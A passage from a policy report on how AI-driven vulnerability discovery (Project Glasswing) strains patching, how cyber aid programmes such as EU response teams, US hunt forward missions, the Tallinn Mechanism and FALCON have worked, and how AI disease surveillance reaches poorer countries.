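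The best public record of the steps before release comes from Project Glasswing. By May 2026 Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, far more than people could quickly check and patch. The partners mostly fix their own software quietly, so outsiders can follow only Anthropic's own search for flaws in open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's early count of reports and fixes, and *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the November count.

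| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a released fix | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled from about 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the number with a fix was still 629 at the end of November.

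Most of the 37,966 vulnerability candidates the model flagged are unconfirmed. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 by November and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Checking is slow because a reviewer has to reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies this human work as the bottleneck. The new service avoids it by sending unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, and had sent nearly 5,000 by October.

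This moves the checking to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwhelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl's developers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, accepted six as minor flaws and still had nine to assess. So some of the reported flaws that nobody has fixed are probably not flaws. Even in May, when Anthropic had sent far fewer reports, some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw.

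VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, considers the programme a failure and counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. According to Cornelißen, the 217 are entries that Anthropic's public list marks as fixed, while the 629 include fixes that maintainers released without answering the company's report. The larger number is the better measure of safety, because users benefit from a fix whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic. Cornelißen also runs a much smaller AI search that checks every finding before reporting it, and developers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. Cornelißen has an interest in that comparison, but it suggests that a few well-checked reports are more useful than many doubtful ones.

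Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) was an early complaint that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic was withholding the details. In May, Anthropic had offered three explanations for the low number of fixes: maintainers had not had much time, some fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. The first explanation has become less convincing because by November some serious flaws had gone more than 90 days without public disclosure. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

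Organisations that own their code have done much better. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser and fixed them all. Business customers used Anthropic's Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. A state that asks a supplier to search its tax software could move as quickly, but only if it still employs or can hire people who understand that software.

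### From a released fix to a protected machine

A fix often has to pass through several companies. Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in the OpenSSL encryption library in 2014, let attackers steal sensitive data from servers. The fix was simple, but many industrial control systems and firewalls contained software that relied on OpenSSL. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) recounts that the owners of those products had to wait weeks for each maker to rebuild and test its own software, and that the update never came if the maker had gone out of business.

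Organisations also overlook machines. In March 2017 Equifax, an American credit agency, received a warning about a flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications. It patched the flaw within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before the company noticed at the end of July. An earlier audit had recommended that Equifax compile an accurate inventory of its systems and automate its patching.

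Staff who know which machines need an update may still delay it, because a bad update can stop a payroll system or a hospital ward's computers. An office can test and install an update overnight, but a power station may have to wait months for its next planned shutdown. A hospital scanner may run an old version of Windows that only the scanner's manufacturer is allowed to change.

Some machines never receive the fix because the developer no longer supports the software. Others run unlicensed copies, whose users may turn off updates for fear of detection. There seem to be no good figures on how patching speed varies with a country's income, but rates of unlicensed software give a rough indication. BSA, a software industry group with an interest in high estimates, estimated that in 2017, 56% of installed software was unlicensed in the Middle East and Africa, compared with 16% in North America.

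The best recent measurements of patch lag come from a yearly study of data breaches by Verizon, the American telecoms company. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as having been used in attacks, down from 38% a year earlier, according to the 2026 edition as quoted by Eclypsium, a device security firm. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, which presumably leaves out the many flaws that organisations never finished fixing. They had done better with equipment exposed to the internet, such as firewalls, fully fixing about 54% of flaws, according to SecurityWeek's account of the previous edition.

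Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that software flaws were also the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31% of breaches. (Tenable sells tools for managing vulnerabilities and supplied data for the study.) According to CPO Magazine, the data end in October 2025. The decline therefore happened before the new models of 2026 added to organisations' work.

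Attackers are much quicker, taking about five days on average by 2023. Developers of AI tools are also shortening their disclosure deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before Anthropic discloses it. Once a patch is available, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before sharing full technical details. An organisation that takes Verizon's median of 43 days to patch would still be vulnerable for almost two weeks after those details are shared.

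Anthropic's reason is that other people's models increasingly find the same flaws, so these flaws no longer stay secret for three months. The company will agree on a different timetable for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. But a flaw in an abandoned program could become public while no one is working on a fix.

### Organisations that have escaped attack so far

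Murphy and Stone ask why so many organisations have neglected patching without suffering for it. They use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that rely on old software, have few security staff and install updates late. These are common even in rich countries. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor login.

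Their explanation is that skilled attackers have been scarce. Breaking into a network took hours of expert work and risked arrest, and a small hospital or town council might not have been worth the effort. A manager who spent little on security and went a year without an incident then saw no reason to spend more.

AI could end this protection by making attacks easier. A model can do much of the expert's work, coach unskilled attackers, and leave police fewer of an attacker's habits to trace. It can also turn a published flaw into a working exploit sooner. One of the two researchers exploited several serious flaws within hours, using a 2024 model, the flaws' public descriptions and the history of changes to the code. An organisation that patched as fast as today's best defenders might therefore still be too slow.

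Slow patching matters to the debate over whether AI favours attack or defence. Murphy and Stone draw on a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that as both sides invest more, the added investment tends to help the attacker at first and the defender later. An organisation that doesn't respond to the threat gains nothing from the defender's later advantage.

Murphy and Stone argue against waiting for an attack before spending, because a wave of attacks would leave everyone competing for the same few specialists and modernising old systems can take years. Much of the harm also falls on other people, such as a hospital's patients, which gives a government a reason to intervene even when delay is cheaper for the organisation.

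Most of this evidence comes from case studies of American companies, and none of it compares rich and poor countries. But the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 fits the prediction.

Murphy and Stone thought that the speed of writing fixes was not holding back security, because developers had fixed 96.9% of the flaws reported by Google's Project Zero team within its deadline. That claim is weaker now that AI models have started sending maintainers thousands of reports. Writing and checking fixes has also become a bottleneck for volunteer maintainers, although a ministry that takes months to install updates would gain little from getting them a week earlier.

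### When faster discovery leaves a country worse off

Suppose that a share *L* of a country's machines can never receive a fix, and that half of the other unpatched machines receive it every *h* days. The share still exposed *t* days after the fix comes out is:

L + (1 − L)·2^(−t/h)

The figures below are invented. In the fast country, 2% of machines can never be patched and the half-life is 10 days. In the slow country, 20% can never be patched and the half-life is 90 days.

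| Days since release | Still exposed in the fast country | Still exposed in the slow country |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 97% |
| 30 | 14% | 83% |
| 90 | 2% | 60% |
| 365 | 2% | 25% |

If attackers need five days to build an exploit, most machines in both countries are still exposed when the attacks begin. The fast country patches nearly all of them within a month, while the slow country still has a quarter of its machines exposed a year later.

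The slow country might have been safer for a while if no developer had looked for the flaw. Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of finding it themselves in any year. If no developer finds it, the average machine is open to attack for about 38 days in the first year. If a developer abroad finds and fixes it on the first day of that year, and attackers then need five days to build an exploit, the figure falls to 17 days in the fast country but rises to 166 in the slow one. The fix leaves the slow country better off only after a little more than three years, by which time attackers would have had about an even chance of finding the flaw anyway.

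The comparison changes if attackers also have good models. Once their chance of finding the flaw on their own within a year passes about 74%, publishing the fix helps even the slow country in the first year. Nobody knows the actual chance, and it must vary widely between programs. Anthropic has seen flaws rediscovered more often, which suggests that the chance is rising. If so, asking developers to search less would protect slow countries less and less. However, a supplier that speeds up discovery has a reason to help those countries install the fixes.

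### Automatic updates, shielding and replacement

Automatic updates shorten the half-life, and replacing old machines reduces the share that can never be patched. In the illustration, halving the slow country's half-life to 45 days would cut its exposure after a month from 83% to 70%. Halving the share of unpatchable machines would cut it only to 81%. After a year, replacement would do more, cutting exposure from 25% to 15%, while faster patching would cut it to 20%.

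Systems that are still supported can also miss fixes. Britain's National Audit Office found that most of the health service devices infected by WannaCry ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had already issued a fix for. Automatic updates suit ordinary office computers like these if the supplier releases them in stages. Murphy and Stone note that services running on a vendor's own computers get fixes fastest, because the vendor installs them. A ministry that moved its records to such a service would get fixes sooner but would depend on the vendor to keep it running.

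The quickest way to protect machines that nobody can update is to shield them. Staff can cut an old machine off from the internet, limit its connections to the few systems it needs, and filter out traffic that tries to use a known flaw. The National Audit Office concluded that properly managed firewalls would have protected health organisations from WannaCry whether or not they had patched. Shielding can also begin before a fix exists, which matters when attackers need only days. But it does little against an intruder who is already inside the network, and staff can't shield a machine they have forgotten. Murphy and Stone think AI could help by building an inventory from logs and network traffic, and that it might have found the server Equifax missed. But every organisation's network is different, so fitting such a tool to each one takes money and time.

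AI-written patches help most where a shortage of programmers causes the delay, as in volunteer projects and a state's own software. Many of Anthropic's Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write fixes. Mythos Preview can also help rebuild old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent some of the most common flaws. Someone still has to review the results, since reviewers in the study by Zhang and colleagues rejected over a third of the patches from two AI tools. For a hospital scanner, the manufacturer would also have to test and approve the change.

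Replacing old systems costs more, but it is easy for a donor to fund. When Microsoft ended routine support for Windows 10 in October 2025, it offered organisations up to three more years of security updates, at a list price of $61 per machine in the first year, doubling each year after that. The full three years cost $427 per machine, so a ministry with 10,000 machines would pay about $4.3 million and still have old computers at the end. A supplier could put that money to better use by helping to buy new ones. Scanners and power-station controls can cost far more to replace, so most poor states will have to shield their old ones for years.

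Governments can also push organisations to act. Murphy and Stone suggest letting people sue companies that lose their data through negligent security, and subsidising security audits for small organisations. Audits suit foreign aid better because they list what needs replacing or shielding, whereas a lawsuit does not help a clinic that has no money.

Suppliers can easily give advance notice of fixes. OpenSSL's developers announce the date and severity of an important fix several days before releasing it, without describing the flaw. A hospital can then schedule staff and downtime, and attackers learn little. A state with many old systems could ask suppliers for the same warning, and for the longer timetable that Anthropic offers for critical infrastructure. But the longer a flaw stays secret while a slow country prepares, the more likely it is that someone else will find it using another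 AI model.

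## What cyber response teams and capacity-building programmes have achieved

Many governments lack the people to install patches, isolate old machines and remove intruders. Richer states have provided them with specialists, equipment and money for years, usually without asking for any restraint in return. This aid is the closest anyone has come to sharing defences on real networks.

### Europe's response teams and reserve

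Twelve EU countries led by Lithuania pool 20 to 22 experts in Cyber Rapid Response Teams, a project they began in 2018. The teams can help any EU country, EU institutions and military missions, and partner countries outside the EU, according to the leaflet *Cyber Rapid Response Teams and Mutual Assistance in Cyber Security (CRRT)* (2025) from PESCO, the EU's framework for joint defence projects.

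In October 2024 the Moldovan government's IT security service asked for a cyber response team to help protect a presidential election and a referendum on joining the EU. Eight countries sent experts to Chisinau. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence describes two groups of experts with different tasks. The experts first studied the Moldovan systems, then tested them for weaknesses with local staff. They also watched for attacks around the vote.

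The teams can move quickly. In February 2022 one was ready to leave for Ukraine in under 24 hours, according to the 2024 edition of PESCO's leaflet. It is much harder to learn what they achieve. The two leaflets list six activations between 2022 and 2024, three of them for Moldova, but don't report what problems the experts found or whether anyone fixed them. A team could meet one of the project's criteria for success, being activated and carrying out a full-scale activity, without making anyone safer.

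The EU also pays private companies to be on call for cyberattacks. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs this scheme, the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, with €36 million over three years. The companies mostly help after an attack, though ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* explains that unused services can go towards prevention. ENISA assesses requests from EU countries but passes those from outside the EU to the European Commission (GIT Sicherheit, 2025).

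The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026) sets out when a country outside the EU can request help from the Reserve. The country must belong to the EU's Digital Europe funding programme, under an agreement that mentions the Reserve. It must also comply with that agreement and have taken adequate steps to prepare for attacks. The attack must hit an important sector, such as energy or health, and either cause serious disruption or threaten to spread into the EU. Helping the country must also fit EU foreign policy. Each authorisation lasts a year at most.

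Moldova qualified in July 2025, and companies from the Reserve began working there that September, the month of its parliamentary election. In June 2026, Ukraine became the second country outside the EU to qualify (FDD, 2026). Both are candidates for EU membership. The requirement to prepare encourages governments to do their own work first, but it could exclude poor states whose lack of preparation is the reason they need help.

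### American "hunt forward" missions

When a foreign government invites it, US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, sends a team to look for intruders on that government's networks. The Americans call this hunting forward, because they hope to find attackers abroad before they reach the United States. The team works beside the host's staff, shares what it finds and takes home information about the intruders' methods. One mission in Lithuania, which ended in 2022, lasted three months.

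The programme grew from about five missions in 2018 to about 25 in 2024, according to MeriTalk (2024). Rudd (2026) told the Senate in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* that it had carried out more than two dozen missions in 2025, and more than 100 deployments to over 30 countries in all.

Most of the recent missions seem to have gone to countries that had hosted the force before. By late 2023 the force had carried out 55 operations in 27 countries, SecurityWeek reported. If the two counts are comparable, it has since carried out at least 45 more missions but added perhaps a dozen new countries at most. MeriTalk names five hosts: Zambia and four NATO members (Lithuania, Latvia, Albania and Canada).

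The clearest public result is the release of more than 90 malware samples from the 2023 missions. Security companies anywhere can use them to recognise the same attackers, which also benefits countries that never hosted a team. Rudd gave no costs, however, and no findings for individual countries.

Rudd commands the force and also directs the NSA, so inviting a team raises the same worry as installing foreign antivirus software. The host can at least watch the team work and send it home.

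Host countries also have to do the repairs themselves. Nathaniel Fick, then the State Department's cyber ambassador, said of American government and military teams that "they cannot fix what they find". Fick was promoting a rival programme, but a ministry without engineers would still have to remove an intruder after the team left.

### The Tallinn Mechanism

Ukraine has received far more help than any other country, much of it through the Tallinn Mechanism, which donor governments launched in 2023 to coordinate civilian cyber aid. A Ukrainian government working group approves each need, and the donors decide which ones to meet. The Government of the Netherlands' *Tallinn Mechanism* (2024) lists security hardware and software, tools that detect intrusions on individual computers, help with incidents, training and satellite terminals. Some of the money therefore goes to keeping officials online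 when Russia damages other connections, rather than to stopping hackers.

The donors had committed €302.6 million by March 2026, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry's *Statement from 9th Tallinn Mechanism Meeting* (2026). That is about eight times the Reserve's three-year budget, and it is for Ukraine alone. They committed more than €200 million of it in the first year, so the monthly pace has since fallen by more than half. New commitments in 2026 include €1 million from Italy, according to Babel's *Italy to allocate another €1 million to strengthen Ukrainian cyber defense* (2026).

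The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine counts more than 25 projects finished or under way, which is again a measure of activity. On 19 December 2024, a day before the donors celebrated raising more than €200 million, a cyberattack knocked out Ukraine's state registers, which hold records such as births and property. The Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Tallinn Mechanism raises €200 million to support Ukraine’s resilience in cyberspace* took the attack as proof that Ukraine needed the help. The attack could equally suggest that the help had failed to protect an important system. Neither reading is well supported without an estimate of how many attacks the new tools stopped.

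The Tallinn Mechanism depends less on one donor now that its administration is shared. Estonia's development agency, ESTDEV, paid for the project office until 2026, when Britain and Italy took over, according to its *Two years of the Tallinn Mechanism*. The donors also opened the mechanism to private companies that year.

### Costa Rica after the ransomware attacks

In April 2022 a Russian-linked gang called Conti broke into Costa Rican government systems, stole data and demanded $10 million. The Finance Ministry's digital services were down for more than two months. President Rodrigo Chaves declared a state of emergency in May, and another attack hit the social security fund at the end of that month. The government then found that 188 of the 226 public institutions it checked had no specialist security staff, according to Q Costa Rica's *Most institutions in Costa Rica do not have cybersecurity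 personnel*.

American experts reached Costa Rica soon after the attacks, but the larger grant took almost a year. In March 2023, the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on U.S. Cybersecurity Support* announced $25 million for a national operations centre and protection for government systems. Agreements signed before an attack can speed up assistance. Lawfare credits them with helping Spain respond quickly in Costa Rica and Australia in Vanuatu.

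The next serious test came in November 2024, when ransomware struck RECOPE, the state company that imports and distributes Costa Rica's fuel. This time the US State Department had a programme ready called FALCON, which keeps private incident-response firms under contract. It had advertised for those contractors that summer, four months before the attack. The Record's *Costa Rica refinery cyberattack was first deployment for new US response program* describes what happened in unusual detail.

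RECOPE told the government, which sent its own experts and asked the United States for help. The Americans supplied emergency software at once and had people working in San José about 36 hours after the request. They stayed about ten days and helped online until mid-December. They and local staff removed the attackers, restored data from backups and strengthened the systems. The investigation found that the RansomHub gang had got in through a phishing email and remained in the systems for several months before demanding $5 million. The whole response cost about $500,000, so FALCON's $10 million fund would pay for about twenty like it.

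The attack disrupted RECOPE's operations for days, compared with months at the Finance Ministry in 2022. But the RECOPE attack was smaller and hit one company's administrative systems, so the aid can't explain the whole difference. Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes, thought the response went more smoothly because the country had begun keeping backups of crucial data on separate servers, which needs no advanced technology.

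The helpers also learned from the response, and the State Department shared details of it with Congress and the FBI. Joint work with the Americans also led to an announcement in December 2024 that groups in China had targeted Costa Rican telecoms and technology systems. *Costa Rica US Cybersecurity Collaboration Uncovers Chinese Espionage*, an article in the US military magazine Diálogo Américas, publicised the finding.

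Costa Rica has used some of the aid to build a lasting team. The cybersecurity directorate at its science ministry, MICITT, had 21 people in 2025, and the ministry says the new capacity helped the government lift the state of emergency. The ministry's own report, *Memoria 2025-2026*, also says the directorate now detects and contains attacks faster, but gives no times. In March 2026 the EU delivered equipment for laboratories that will study attacks and trace who carried them out.

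### Aid and the choice of 5G suppliers

Costa Rica's case is also the closest of these to a trade of restraint for help with defence. Estado de la Nación's *Relaciones Estados Unidos-Costa Rica* (2025), a study from a Costa Rican research programme, describes how senior American officials offered help with cybersecurity while pressing the country to keep Chinese companies out of its 5G network.

On 21 August 2023, the American general Laura Richardson announced a further $9.8 million for a cyber centre at Costa Rica's security ministry. Two days later President Chaves signed a decree that barred 5G suppliers from countries outside the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime that China has not joined. President Biden praised the policy soon afterwards. The study doesn't document an explicit bargain, and Chaves had his own reasons to worry about security after 2022, but the two governments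 plainly discussed cyber aid and 5G together.

When the state telecoms company asked for bids that autumn, Huawei offered to build the company's network for $9.7 million, and the next lowest bid was $22.2 million. If the bids were for comparable work, excluding Huawei would cost an extra $12.5 million. That is more than Richardson's grant but well below the two American grants' total of $34.8 million.

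A trade union then challenged the decree, and a court briefly suspended it. In 2025 the United States cancelled the visas of several legislators who had opposed the decree, and of a judge on the constitutional court, where a case about it was pending. A government that promises to forgo frontier AI in return for defences could face similar pressure if its parliament or courts later objected.

### How the emergency programmes compare

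| Programme | Who can ask | Speed | Known cost | Known activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rapid response teams | EU countries, institutions and missions; partner countries | Under 24 hours to be ready, in 2022 | No public figure | Six activations, 2022–24 |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | EU countries and institutions; Moldova and Ukraine | No public figure | €36 million over three years | First use outside the EU in September 2025 |
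| Hunt forward | Governments that invite the US military | No public figure | No public figure | More than 100 deployments |
| Tallinn Mechanism | Ukraine | Varies by project | €302.6 million committed | More than 25 projects |
| FALCON | Governments that ask the State Department | About 36 hours in Costa Rica | $500,000 for that response | One response by January 2025 |

### Programmes that build institutions

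Longer-term programmes try to make countries less dependent on emergency visits. In August 2021, the World Bank set up a cybersecurity trust fund with money from several donors. The fund pays for research, assessments of individual countries' preparedness, and exchanges between officials. Across all its projects, the Bank supported 64 countries between 2015 and 2024, according to eTrade for all's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience in Developing Countries*.

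These projects reach poorer countries than the emergency teams usually do. The World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) reports new national response teams in Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic, and an improved one in Rwanda. The Bank also gets laws passed by making reforms a condition of general budget support. Cameroon, for example, adopted a civil registration law in 2024 before receiving its money. A supplier of shared defences could similarly require a country to appoint a response team and list its critical systems before delivering the tools.

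The Bank's evidence of success is mostly that these institutions exist. It notes that Ghana ranked first in western and central Africa in a 2024 cybersecurity index, after support that began in 2006. But that index mainly scores laws, organisations and training, so a country can score well even while intruders have access to its government's systems.

Regional centres train officials from several countries in one place. Singapore and Bangkok each host one for Southeast Asia. The EU is now paying for several in Ukraine, along with an international centre where staff can practise on simulated attacks. This training suits small states that can't run their own courses, although trained officials may soon leave for better-paid jobs in banks.

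The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise coordinates cyber capacity-building by bringing together governments that want help and those that offer it. It has more than 260 members and partners, including over 60 countries. The United States was instrumental in founding it, according to Pawlak and Painter (2026). Painter was the State Department's top cyber diplomat at the time. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the forum and other bodies the administration considered duplicative and inefficient, according to ITIF's *America’s Cyber Withdrawal Needs a Replacement* (2026).

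The UN might take over some of this work. In 2026 it opened a permanent forum on cybersecurity, the Global Mechanism, with one group devoted to capacity building. Every member state can take part, whatever its alliances. But the forum decides by consensus, and Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that governments have not settled how to start a voluntary fund that many developing countries want. The capacity-building group currently has no money to distribute and is due to hold its first meeting from 7 to 11 December 2026.

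### The missing evaluations

Independent evidence on all these programmes is thin. *Cyber Capacity Building Impact Evaluation*, from Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), blames weak and inconsistently used methods, which prevent donors from measuring impact or comparing projects. Participants at a workshop described in GCSCC's *Driving impact* added that there was little money for evaluation and that the cost fell on the organisations running the projects. There were no data on long-term results.

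Britain publishes more than most donors. The UK government's *CSSF Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (23/24)* for its cyber programme in Africa found that the programme had achieved almost all its outputs, such as courses and awareness campaigns, but independent monitoring had only just begun. The review also suggested that the programme might do more to protect critical infrastructure and the public sector, which is closer to what a state would want from shared defences. A parallel UK government review for the Indo-Pacific rated each output separately.

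Donors could cheaply get a useful measure of this help without guessing how many attacks it had prevented. A team that tests a ministry's network could return six months later and count how many of the weaknesses it found are still open. If more ministries wanted help than the teams could visit, the donor could choose the first group at random and test both groups at the end.

### Terms for a programme of shared defences

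Consent has worked best where the recipient settled it in advance, as in FALCON's contracts and Spain's agreement with Costa Rica. A state that forgoes frontier AI could do the same for AI tools by agreeing which networks a foreign team may enter, what data it may copy and who can order it to leave. Approving each need itself, as Ukraine does, would also protect the state from tools that suit the donor more than they suit the state.

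Foreigners and Costa Ricans worked together on RECOPE's recovery, so a programme should plan for local staff too. A supplier could pay a few local specialists for several years. If each earned $40,000 a year, the amount FALCON spent on one emergency would pay four people for about three years.

Funding for cyber assistance has been less dependable than the speed of response. When the Trump administration froze foreign aid in early 2025, Costa Rica got a waiver. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said this was because it had used American help in ways that also benefited the United States. VOA (2025) reported that Rubio promised to put trusted partners and allies first. A restraining state with weaker ties to Washington might not have got a waiver. The Reserve's one-year authorisations are less abrupt, but a promise to forgo frontier AI could last for decades, and the recipient would want its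 defences guaranteed for more than a year.

None of these programmes publicly describes giving recipients a frontier model. Cyber Command has an AI task force in the same unit that runs the hunt forward missions. Rudd told the Senate that some of the task force's pilot projects already affect operations, but did not say whether teams use them on partners' networks. The EU may have the easiest way to help recipients with a frontier model, because ENISA manages the Reserve and has had Mythos 5 since September. If Anthropic's terms allowed it, the agency could use the model to search Moldovan government software for flaws and send Moldova the results.

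That would again help a country close to its donor. The emergency schemes have mostly served allies and candidates for membership, partly because donors trust them and partly because Russia often attacks them. The World Bank reaches poorer states but doesn't send anyone within 36 hours. If a treaty offered shared defences to every state that forgoes frontier AI, its emergency service would have to accept requests from countries that no powerful government considers a close partner.

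## How far AI disease surveillance reaches into poorer countries

Disease surveillance is the one kind of shared defence that most poor countries already receive, and they aren't asked to give up anything for it. The World Health Organization (WHO) offers its Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources system (EIOS) free to its member states and supports them with training, according to AMSA International's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security* (2025). A supplier that wanted to reward a state for forgoing frontier AI would have to offer something the state still lacks, usually something other than software.

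### From a local report to an international warning

Epidemic intelligence means collecting and checking reports and data to detect outbreaks early. Some of the data come from clinics and laboratories, which count cases of listed diseases and send the totals to the health ministry, often once a week. The rest come from informal sources, such as news stories about unexplained deaths or social media posts from worried people. AI has helped most with these informal sources, because they produce far too much material for people to read.

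By 2022, EIOS was gathering material from more than 13,000 sources, according to *The World Health Organization’s public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Togami, Griffith and colleagues, 2022). Software translates the items, groups copies of the same story, and tags each one by disease, symptom and place, and then an analyst reads what remains.

*Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) follows an imaginary case through the later steps. An analyst at WHO headquarters finds an article about deaths from fever, vomiting and diarrhoea in a northern province. The illness looks like cholera, but past records show that cholera is rare there and kills a smaller share of patients. After talking to cholera specialists, the analyst asks WHO's office in the country to check. WHO treats the report as a real event only after the office confirms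 it with the health ministry the next day.

WHO staff next assess how much harm the outbreak could do and whether it could cross borders, which takes two or three days in this example. They post a warning on a closed website for governments' designated health contacts, and issue a public notice if the outbreak keeps growing. The affected country has to isolate and treat patients and trace their contacts, with outside help if it asks. Software does much of the work before an analyst gets involved, but little afterward.

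### The main systems

| System | Who runs it | How it works | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIOS | WHO, with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre | Software sorts public reports for analysts to check | Member states and eligible organisations |
| ProMED | International Society for Infectious Diseases | Experts edit reports from doctors, officials and the press | The public |
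| HealthMap | Boston Children's Hospital | Software maps online reports | The public |
| BEACON | Boston University | AI gathers reports and experts review them | The public |
| BlueDot | A company in Toronto | Software and analysts combine reports with travel data | Mainly paying customers |
| EPIWATCH | University of New South Wales, Sydney | Software searches public reports for diseases and symptoms | Health agencies and researchers |

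Several of these systems detected COVID-19 at almost the same time. On 30 December 2019, an urgent notice from Wuhan's health authority about unexplained pneumonia leaked online. HealthMap's software picked up the news that day but rated it only three out of five for seriousness. An editor at ProMED, who had already begun looking into the rumours, published a fuller alert about half an hour later, according to the Associated Press. BlueDot warned its customers the next day. All of them relied on doctors in Wuhan noticing the disease and on somebody leaking the notice.

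People shed many viruses in their stools, so sequencing sewage can reveal infections that nobody has reported. British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage in 2022, although it had not paralysed anyone in the city. Few households in sub-Saharan Africa are connected to a sewer, but polio programmes have long sampled open drains instead.

Laboratories also sequence samples from patients. An ordinary genetic test detects only the pathogens it was designed to detect. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can identify a pathogen the doctor never suspected, but it costs more and needs specialised staff.

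### How early and how accurately the systems work

South Korea's disease agency tested EIOS in live use from June to October 2023. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system supplied 99,945 items, in which eight trained staff found 2,844 signals worth checking and 425 events that might threaten the country. The agency learned of eight of these events an average of 20 days before WHO posted them. The longest leads were 41 days for dengue in Chad and 38 days for diphtheria in Guinea.

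Those 20 days overstate the advantage. WHO posts an event only after checking it, so it may have known about some of the eight events much earlier. The agency also learned of seven others from WHO's closed website.

In *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026) describe how Germany's public health institute measured what its analysts would miss. Over two weeks in July 2023, the team reported 20 signals. A search of 56 selected EIOS sources returned 15 of them on the day the analysts looked. Searching more than 1,000 sources would have added one signal and gained about half a day, but it would have meant reading 35,546 articles instead of 1,138. The study could count only signals the team had found by some route, so the true share missed was probably higher.

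The other four signals came from restricted channels, including the EU's own early warning system. A poor country outside the EU could have had access to all of EIOS's sources and still missed those signals.

Both studies show what a rich country can learn about outbreaks abroad. The best figure for poorer countries watching their own territory comes from WHO's African region. In *Building the future of public health intelligence* (2025), Medialdea Carrera, El Sabri and colleagues, who all work for WHO, report that EIOS was the first source for nearly half of the public health events there between 2018 and 2023. The figure doesn't measure how much time EIOS saved or how many outbreaks nobody noticed. Etien Luc Koua, who manages this work for WHO in Africa, says in an interview that epidemic intelligence has cut detection time from seven days to two (ICT&health, *How data and AI help detect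 and fight Ebola outbreaks*, 2026). That can't be true of every outbreak, since the Ebola outbreak he was discussing had spread for at least two months before WHO heard of it.

Tests on past outbreaks are easier to run because the answer is already known. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge, 2022) compared HealthMap and EIOS reports with official influenza data, country by country. It counted a detection as timely if it came within two weeks before or after the start of the outbreak. Kim and colleagues note that the systems did best in high-income countries. Influenza is also a fairly easy test, since journalists everywhere know its name, whereas the news may first report a new disease as a curse or a poisoning.

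### Why people still check the alerts

Real outbreaks are rare among the reports a system collects, so even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 10,000 reports arrive in a day and five concern real outbreaks. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 90% of those five and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average, analysts therefore receive about 100 false alarms and four or five reports of real outbreaks.

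That is still far fewer than 10,000. But at 15 minutes each, 104 reports take 26 hours, more than three people can do in a working day. Raising the sensitivity to 99% would hardly change the workload, though the system would miss a real report about once every 20 days instead of every other day. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut the number of reports to read to 14 or 15, nearly a third of them real. A ministry with one analyst would save more time from the higher specificity.

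Current language models may well do better than these figures. The Korean and German tests date from 2023, and WHO added more AI to EIOS with version 2.0, launched in October 2025. The Joint Research Centre, the EU's research service, still thinks people have to oversee such tools before health agencies use them in earnest. Its *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) reports exploratory work which found that AI can draw scattered outbreak reports together faster than people can.

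An AI system that gets better at reading outbreak reports still can't confirm whether they are true. Somebody has to visit the affected village, examine patients and take blood. A false report of Ebola can keep traders and tourists away from a country for weeks.

### Countries, languages and laboratories

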